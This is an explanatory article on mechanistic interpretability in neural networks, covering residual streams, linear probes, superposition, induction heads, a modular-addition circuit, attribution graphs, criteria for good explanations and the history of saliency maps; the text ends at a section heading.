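# Mechanistic interpretability and its relation to linear probes, principal component analysis and activation steering

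## What is inside a language model that could be explained?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers look for the working parts inside the network and the causal steps that connect them. They share some of their tools with three simpler techniques. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's internal numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which those numbers vary most. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the internal numbers while the network runs, to change its behaviour. All three techniques use directions in the same space. A direction that detects or changes a behaviour does not necessarily explain it, because that depends on what the internal numbers are and what the researcher wants to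 know about them.

A language model acquires its abilities through training. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes as it processes a particular input. Each activation is a list of numbers, or vector, for one layer and one position in the input.

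Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3), and a final multiplication turns the result at each position into a score for every possible next token. Each layer consists of a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block.

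Neither part replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is what that layer's attention heads add, and $m^{(i)}$ is what its MLP block adds. The stream starts as the token's own vector, $r^{(0)}$, so after any layer it is the sum of that vector and every contribution so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. A contribution stays in the stream until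 a later component cancels it by adding its negative, and the paper reports hints that some heads and neurons do this.

Attention heads move information between positions. At a given token, a head assigns a share of attention to that token and each one before it, mixes information from their residual streams in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream at its own position. In "Marie grew up in Paris, so she speaks", a head at the last word might add information about Paris, which would make "French" more likely as the next token.

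An MLP block works on one position at a time, and its units are neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron multiplies each number in the residual stream by a separate weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. (Many recent models multiply two such totals together.) The result is a single number, the neuron's value. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neuron then multiplies this value by one fixed vector and adds the product to the residual stream.

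The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions to hold their output.

### Directions and projections

An activation with three numbers is a point in ordinary space, and the same arithmetic works for one with five thousand, even though nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a vector of length one. Projecting an activation onto a direction means taking the dot product of the two vectors, which is done by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The resulting number is how far the activation extends in that direction.

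Take the activation $h = (4, 1, 6)$ and the direction $d = (\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$. The projection is

$$h \cdot d = \tfrac43 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac{12}{3} = 6.$$

So $h$ is the sum of $6d = (2, 4, 4)$, which lies along $d$, and a remainder $(2, -3, 2)$, which is perpendicular to $d$ because their dot product is zero. The projection does not include the remainder, so a very different activation, such as $(2, 9, -1)$, can also have a projection of 6. Adding a positive multiple of $d$ raises the projection without changing the remainder. For example, adding $3d = (1, 2, 2)$ to $h$ gives $(5, 3, 8)$, whose projection is 9.

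A linear probe takes the dot product of a model's activations with a direction, and activation steering adds a vector to the activations. A neuron also starts with a dot product, between the residual stream and its input weights, so the next layer can detect a property in a single step if that property lies along a direction.

That is one reason to expect models to use directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that many of the concepts a model works with correspond to directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made the phrase popular. In its version, each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$, and the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. A feature here is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as the fact that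 a text is in French. Other work uses the word more loosely. DeepMind's *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology* separates three things it can mean, which need not match: the property itself, the pattern with which a network represents the property, and an item found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns a large set of candidate directions.

The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on analogies of this kind but fell below 30% on a larger and more varied test.

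The survey also distinguishes the strong claim that every feature is a direction from the weak claim that some features are. The strong claim is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a spiral. The weak claim has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the claim doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the hypothesis for one model, one location inside it, one feature and one set of data.

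Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how researchers define the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model had a direction for whose piece it was. Sometimes researchers find no such direction even for things a model has learned well. In the models studied so far, the relation between a country and its capital is close to linear, but the relation between a company and its chief executive is not, perhaps because companies and their chief executives appear together less often in training data.

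### Why single neurons are hard to read

If each feature had its own neuron, a researcher could label the neurons one by one. There is some reason to hope for this, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which sets those axes apart from all other directions. The residual stream has no such special axes. If one rotated the stream, and rotated every weight matrix connected to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect any single number in the stream to stand for a feature.

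Even in MLP blocks, and in similar layers of image models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors offered what became the standard explanation, called superposition. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that are not quite perpendicular.

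The smallest interesting case is three features in a plane. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, but three can spread out evenly at 120 degrees:

$$W_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad W_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad W_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The overlap between any two of the three directions, measured by their dot product, is about $-0.5$. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation is $(1, 0)$ and its projections onto the three directions are $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. Feature 1 therefore affects the readings for the other two, but a ReLU turns the negative readings into zero and leaves $1, 0, 0$, which correctly shows that only feature 1 is present. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the readings after the ReLU are $0.5, 0.5, 0$, so both features appear at half strength. If all three are present at strength 1, their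 vectors cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, so that they seldom occur together.

The same picture shows how polysemantic neurons would arise. If each axis of the plane is a neuron, the horizontal neuron responds to all three features and the vertical one to two of them. Rotating the triangle doesn't avoid this overlap, because with three features and only two neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature.

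Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were almost always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

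An overlap of one half is large, but directions can overlap less in spaces with more dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, yet the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$ for any fixed tolerance. The analysis in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also gives an exponential number under the stricter condition that a linear readout must be able to recover each feature. These results only show what is possible. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their toy networks resembled real ones.

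In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than this account implies. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the best-known polysemantic examples in image models to flaws in an old architecture and to weak tools. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's value) have one main role. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron values at each step in a related model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some were truly polysemantic.

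Part of the disagreement is about whether to look only at what activates a neuron or also at what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in response to both a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only the inputs that activate it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

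A model can be hard to read even when each of its neurons is clear, because it can use so many of them for a single token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell with model size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

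The disagreement is mostly about MLP neurons. Its outcome matters less for the residual stream, which has no special axes and receives output from far more neurons than it has dimensions. Researchers usually apply probes, PCA and steering vectors to the residual stream, so they need directions there regardless of who is right about neurons.

### Three questions about one activation

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the residual stream that separates French text from English text. She can ask what information the activation contains, what happens if she changes it, or how the network computes and uses it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, because each needs different evidence.

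A toy model shows the difference between the information an activation contains and the information the model uses. Its activation is $(5, 5)$ for French text and $(0, 0)$ for English, and its later layers use only the second number. The first number always identifies French correctly, so it contains information about the language. But if a researcher takes an English text and changes the first number from 0 to 5, the output stays the same, because the later layers don't use that number. If she changes the second number to 5 instead, the model starts to write French.

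Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a representation has formed from whether the model uses it. By their definition, a feature has formed if some linear formula recovers it from the activation with an error below a stated limit on a stated set of data. The model uses the feature if a specified change to the activation produces the matching change in the output. A probe can determine whether a feature has formed, but no matter how accurate it is, it cannot establish that the model uses the feature.

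A successful change shows that something downstream responds to the second number, but not which heads or neurons respond, what they do with it, or how earlier layers produced the 5. Those layers might have recognised French words, counted accented letters, or copied the language of the document's first line. To find out, one has to trace the circuit, the set of components and connections that carry out the computation. On ordinary French documents, the three mechanisms would give the same activation, probe accuracy and response to steering. Their activations would differ on a French text typed without accents, or on one with an English title.

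## What does mechanistic interpretability try to explain?

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program. A programmer writes source code, with meaningful names and a readable order, and a compiler translates it into a binary file of machine instructions. Someone who has only the binary can work out what the program does at each step and write that down as readable code. In a neural network, the weights correspond to the binary. Unlike a compiled program, though, the network never had source code, so a short, readable version may not exist.

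Elhage and colleagues tried the idea on transformers with one or two layers and no MLP blocks. In the one-layer model, the weights of each attention head reduce to tables of three-token patterns: an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the head makes more likely. These tables explain some odd mistakes. How much a head attends to an earlier token depends on both that token and the current one, but what it copies depends only on the earlier token. Suppose a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and promotes "mind", as in "keep it in mind", and also attends from "at" back to "keep" and promotes "bay", as in "keep them at bay". The head copies the same information from "keep" in both cases, so it must also promote "keep it in bay" and "keep them at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

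Even a complete account can be too long to use. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one of these tables has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues concluded that they understood the one-layer model the way one understands a large database. They understood the algorithm fully, but nobody could hold the whole model in mind.

The approach came from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of a neural network and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models.

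For example, Olah and colleagues described a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which one neuron in the middle of the network detects cars. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels in the lower part, so the weights show how it recognises a car. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which they called "superposition". They also studied a family of neurons that respond to curves, and used their account of how these neurons work to set all the weights of a substitute by hand. The substitute behaved much like the original.

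They had less evidence for the third claim, which they called universality. They had found curve detectors in four image-model architectures and described this evidence as anecdotal. If universality is false, researchers can still study circuits, but they may have to start again with each important model.

### How two attention heads continue a pattern

The best-known circuit in language models contains an induction head. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

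Explaining this requires the rule by which a head distributes its attention. The head computes a vector called a key from the residual stream at each position, and a vector called a query from the stream at the current position. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}$$

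Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. (Most models also divide the dot products by a constant.) A separate set of weights determines what the head copies from the positions that receive attention.

The circuit uses two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "sat", it adds a vector to the residual stream that identifies the previous token as "cat".
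2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from the updated residual stream. The key at "sat" now contains the information that "cat" came before.
3. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches the keys of positions that follow an earlier "cat". Most of its attention therefore goes to "sat".
4. The head copies the token it attends to, by adding a vector that raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

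A standard one-layer transformer can't do this, because the initial vector for "sat" contains no information about which token came before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the mechanism to its smallest form, a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLP blocks.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested the explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

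$$k'_j = \alpha\, k_j + (1-\alpha)\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. This mixture replaces the previous-token head, so if the explanation is right, one layer should now be enough. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the extent to which a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. One-layer models showed the large improvement in in-context learning only with the altered keys. Deeper models showed it earlier in training with the altered keys than without them.

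The circuit works for any A and B, including pairs that never occur in ordinary text. When Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right places. The mechanism also predicts particular mistakes. Olsson and colleagues found that one of a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter book got worse as induction heads formed. The text had mentioned "Mrs Dursley", so when "Mrs" appeared again the model predicted "Dursley", but the next word was "Potter".

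In larger models, the term "induction head" usually refers to a head's behaviour. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes the model more likely to predict it. A head can meet this definition without using the four steps above. Elhage and colleagues mention a second possible algorithm, for models that store each token's position in the residual stream. Some heads that meet the definition do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one such head attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another gave about 65% of its attention to the correct earlier examples of an invented pattern, such as a month followed by an animal.

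### Removing and replacing activations

Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by interfering with it and checking whether the model's behavior changes as the mechanism implies it should. The simplest test is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero. Olsson and colleagues ablated individual heads more than 50,000 times across a collection of models. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They had no ablations for their largest models, where their main evidence was timing. Induction heads formed during the same short stretch of training in which the models acquired over 75% of their final in-context learning. They pointed out that both changes could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine the work of different layers.

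*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided causal evidence for somewhat larger models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models had to predict invented token sequences. After the researchers ablated all the induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before but still beat chance. Ablating enough parts of a model could damage it whatever those parts do, so the researchers also tested the effect of ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random. This reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all.

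Ablation can also understate a component's importance. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little, because the other remains.

Activation patching is a more specific test. A researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies one activation from one run into the other. Consider these two short texts, in which each letter stands for a token:

- A B C D A
- E B C D A

An induction head should promote B at the end of the first text but not the second, where A has not occurred earlier and there is no pattern to continue. According to the explanation above, the decisive difference is at B, where the previous-token head records "after A" in the first run and "after E" in the second. If the researcher copies only that head's output at B from the first run into the second, the induction head should promote B at the end of the second text too, even though A never came before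 B in that text.

Suppose that the score for B is 10 in the first run, 2 in the second, and 8 in the second run after patching. The patch has restored

$$\frac{8-2}{10-2} = 75\%$$

of the difference. The remaining quarter must depend on something else, perhaps another previous-token head. The result also depends on which two texts the researcher compares. A component that behaves identically in both runs will have no effect when patched, even if the model could not complete the pattern without it.

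### A small network that adds by rotation

Induction heads explain one behaviour among many, but Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out nearly the whole computation of a small network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered almost all of the others correctly.

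A clock works in a similar way, with 12 in place of 113. Seven hours after eight o'clock it is three o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. They add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, and 3 is at 90 degrees.

The network does not add angles directly. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

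$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

On the clock, 8 has cosine $-0.5$ and sine $-0.87$, while 7 has cosine $-0.87$ and sine $-0.5$. The formulas give a cosine of 0 and a sine of about 1, the point at 90 degrees. The last step compares this point with every possible answer $c$ by computing $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$. The result is 1 for the correct answer, 3. It is 0.87 for 2 and 4, and $-1$ for 9, which is opposite 3 on the clock.

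Nanda and colleagues' network uses five circles at once. On each of them, the number $a$ lies at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The score of an answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each circle. A single circle would leave very little margin for error, because two wrong answers would always score 0.998 when the right one scored 1. Those two close rivals differ from circle to circle. For an answer that is too high or too low by one, the five cosines are about 0.71, $-0.37$, $-0.65$, $-0.69$ and $-0.97$. If all the circles had equal weight, this answer would score about $-2$ and the correct one would score 5.

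The vectors that the network looks up for $a$ and $b$ supply the cosines and sines. The attention heads and neurons approximately compute the products, and the output weights make the comparison with each $c$. Nanda and colleagues found that these output weights depend almost entirely on ten directions in the space of neuron values, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each circle. For each of 433 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency (one value of $k$) accounted for more than 85% of the variation.

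They then changed the network in several ways and measured its loss, which is lower when its predictions are better. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' values with the formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
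| Remove all frequencies except the five from the answer scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not. This is strong evidence that the network uses the circles. The network did slightly better without the remaining activity, which suggests that much of it was noise.

The explanation also helped make sense of grokking, in which networks learning this task first memorise the training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the final algorithm used, they could measure its progress throughout training. The algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while accuracy on new examples remained low. Accuracy then rose suddenly as the pressure in training towards small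 weights removed the memorised answers.

Other networks may learn a different algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition, and that simple networks without attention use many more frequencies than one-layer transformers. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that the different networks share. Whether universality holds may therefore depend on how detailed the description of a circuit is.

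A mechanism can also look more complicated than it is if researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested that they worked in a less interpretable way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the choice of mathematical tool. Among the remainders after division by a prime number, every number except zero is a power of a single number, so multiplication can be done by adding exponents. With remainders after division by 7, for example, $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, so $2 \times 6 = 3^5 = 5$. The network had turned multiplication into addition on a circle, and its activity showed only a few frequencies once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent.

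### Tracing single answers in a large model

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and larger circuits. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) automated part of this work by narrowing the question to how a model arrives at its next token for one prompt. Their method traces those steps and presents them as an attribution graph.

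The method begins with a replacement model. Because MLP neurons are often hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all the MLP blocks. It is related to a sparse autoencoder and has many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and later ones.

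To study a prompt, the researchers run the original model on it and record the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales its activations. They keep both fixed in the replacement model. They also add error nodes, which make up the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's imitation of it. With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and input tokens. If one earlier feature contributes 3, another contributes 2 and an error node contributes $-1$, the later feature receives 4. The graph shows these contributions as arrows. To make it readable, the researchers remove the weak arrows and group similar features.

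Lindsey and colleagues used the method on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The model also used a direct route from Dallas to "Austin". To test the route through Texas, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

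Results this clear were not typical. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They presented their published examples as successes and cautioned that even these captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Some of the gaps come from the method's design. A graph that takes attention patterns as given cannot explain why a head attended to one word and not another. It also cannot explain what an error node contributes. Anthropic's website for this research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists two follow-ups from July 2025. One adds explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, and the other uses a toy model to study how a transcoder can misrepresent the mechanism it imitates.

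Researchers outside Anthropic can also use the method through the free software *circuit-tracer*, which computes the graphs for openly available models. Users can change the value of a feature to test whether the output changes as expected from the graph. Anthropic (2025) wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. According to an assessment on Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the interactive graphs, existing tools are imperfect but already good enough to answer many important questions. Researchers who consider neurons readable can instead trace connections between the neurons themselves, which avoids the errors of a trained substitute.

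### When does an explanation succeed?

The most common standard for an explanation is faithfulness, which usually means that the explanation predicts the model's outputs. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. A circuit can pass this test and still leave out something important. For example, if either of two attention heads can complete a pattern alone, a circuit that contains only one of them gives the right output, but a reader would wrongly expect the model to fail without that head.

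A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues (2022) tested for completeness in *Interpretability in the Wild* by removing the same components from the proposed circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit is complete, both should change in the same way. They studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The test was useful because, when they removed the attention heads that normally copy "Mary" to the output, other heads took over much of the copying.

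An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly even if the model doesn't follow the steps it proposes. For example, a list of all 12,769 sums would predict every correct answer of Nanda and colleagues' network, but would describe poorly how the network finds them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. The list of sums has no intermediate steps, whereas the explanation with circles makes predictions about the embedding, the neurons and the output weights.

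Geiger and colleagues (2023) formalise this idea in their theory of causal abstraction. A researcher writes the explanation as a simple program and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. Changing a variable in the program should then have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. In the Dallas example, the program would find the state and then look up its capital. Setting the state to California makes the program answer "Sacramento", and Claude gave the same answer when its Texas features were replaced with California ones. This test supports only the step from the state to its capital. It does not show how the model recognised that Dallas is in Texas, and the program would still be wrong about part of the computation if it left out the model's shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

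Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want a continuous causal chain from input to output, a demand they draw from the philosopher Wesley Salmon and others. The four steps of the induction circuit come close to providing one. An attribution graph has a break wherever an important arrow begins at an error node. The demand is one of four conditions in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires explanations to be:

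- **Model-level:** they explain the neural network itself, apart from the software around it, such as the procedure that picks a token from the model's probabilities.
- **Ontic:** they refer to things that really exist in the network, and not just to useful fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** they give the steps that lead from cause to effect, where a correlation or a general law would leave those steps out.
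- **Falsifiable:** they make predictions that a test could prove wrong.

Olah and colleagues had already given an example of the last condition in *Zoom In*: anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights. The condition about the model is limiting in practice, because an AI agent may combine a model with tools, stored notes and other models, and an account of the network alone may not explain what the whole system does.

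Two explanations can appear to meet all these conditions and still contradict each other. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, both of which had seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest preferring explanations that are simple, correctly predict new observations, and are hard to adjust to fit contrary evidence.

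How much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose. A researcher can leave out many small effects when making a crude change to a model's behaviour, but not when trying to guarantee that the model will never behave in a certain way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore argue that one can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision, and that the choice reflects what the researcher values.

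Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed one partly because others had used several definitions inconsistently, which made methods hard to compare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving. It includes studies from as early as the 1980s in the field's history, long before anyone used the name.

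## Why is it called "mechanistic"?

Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work on circuits apart from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's output. Olah explained the choice in two 2024 social media posts, which *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reproduces in its bibliography.

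Around 2018 Olah worked at Google Brain, then a Google AI laboratory, where many of his colleagues deeply distrusted saliency maps. The maps had put one senior colleague off the whole subject, and shortly before Olah left, this colleague told him matter-of-factly that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted people like this to realise that he was doing something quite different, and to give interpretability another chance. When he later started an interpretability team at OpenAI, he used the term for the team's goal, to "understand how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms".

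Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first public use to the series of articles that *Zoom In* opened in March 2020. There the word appears in a note on contributions, which says that Olah began in 2018 to study "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Olah and colleagues also write that interpretability researchers worried others found their work too qualitative and unscientific, and reply that microscopes languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings of what he saw through one.

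Saliency maps were the obvious contrast because machine learning research was then mostly about images. Saphra analysed the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and found that over three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference, where language researchers publish.

### Why researchers lost trust in saliency maps

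An image classifier gives each possible label a score. The simplest saliency map takes the score $S$ for one label, such as "bird", and works out for each pixel $x_i$ how quickly the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

$$E_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Pixels with large values appear bright in the map. Researchers devised many variants and often judged them by how convincing the pictures looked. One variant multiplies each value by the pixel's brightness. Another, Guided Backpropagation, sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network's ReLUs.

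In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains its learning should change a great deal. In another test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network. That network could only memorise the labels, so it got over 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a properly trained network. They pointed out that if an explanation stayed the same when someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, it could never have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

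Plain gradients passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. Its maps barely changed as the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained network. The maps that multiply by brightness were misleading in a subtler way. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers.

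Multiplying a gradient map by the image can hide the map's dependence on the model's weights. Suppose a classifier of two-pixel images has the score $S = 3x_1 - x_2$ after training, and randomising the weights changes this to $S = -2x_1 + 5x_2$. The gradient map changes from $(3, -1)$ to $(-2, 5)$. If the first pixel is bright and the second is black, $x = (1, 0)$, multiplying by brightness gives $(3, 0)$ before randomisation and $(-2, 0)$ after. The sign changes, but both maps highlight only the first pixel because the second is black in the image, so which pixels light up depends mostly on the image.

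Later work weakened part of this result. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the outcome of the randomisation tests depends on the images. In tasks where each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one. The 2018 tests still show how easily people can mistake an outline for an explanation, but they do not show that Guided Backpropagation's maps are always independent of the model.

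Even a saliency map that passes every test shows only which parts of the input matter, such as the wheels and windows when a network recognises a car. Barez and colleagues point out that it does not show how the network represents those pixels in its activations or uses them in later layers. The weights in Olah's car circuit show some of this.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have since taken up gradients themselves. Activation patching requires a new run of the model for every activation it replaces. Attribution patching estimates the effect of many replacements at once, by multiplying the change in each activation, from $h$ to $h'$, by the gradient of the score:

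$$\Delta S \approx (h' - h) \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial h}$$

This resembles a saliency map for the inside of the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the field has abandoned the distinction it was named for.

### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

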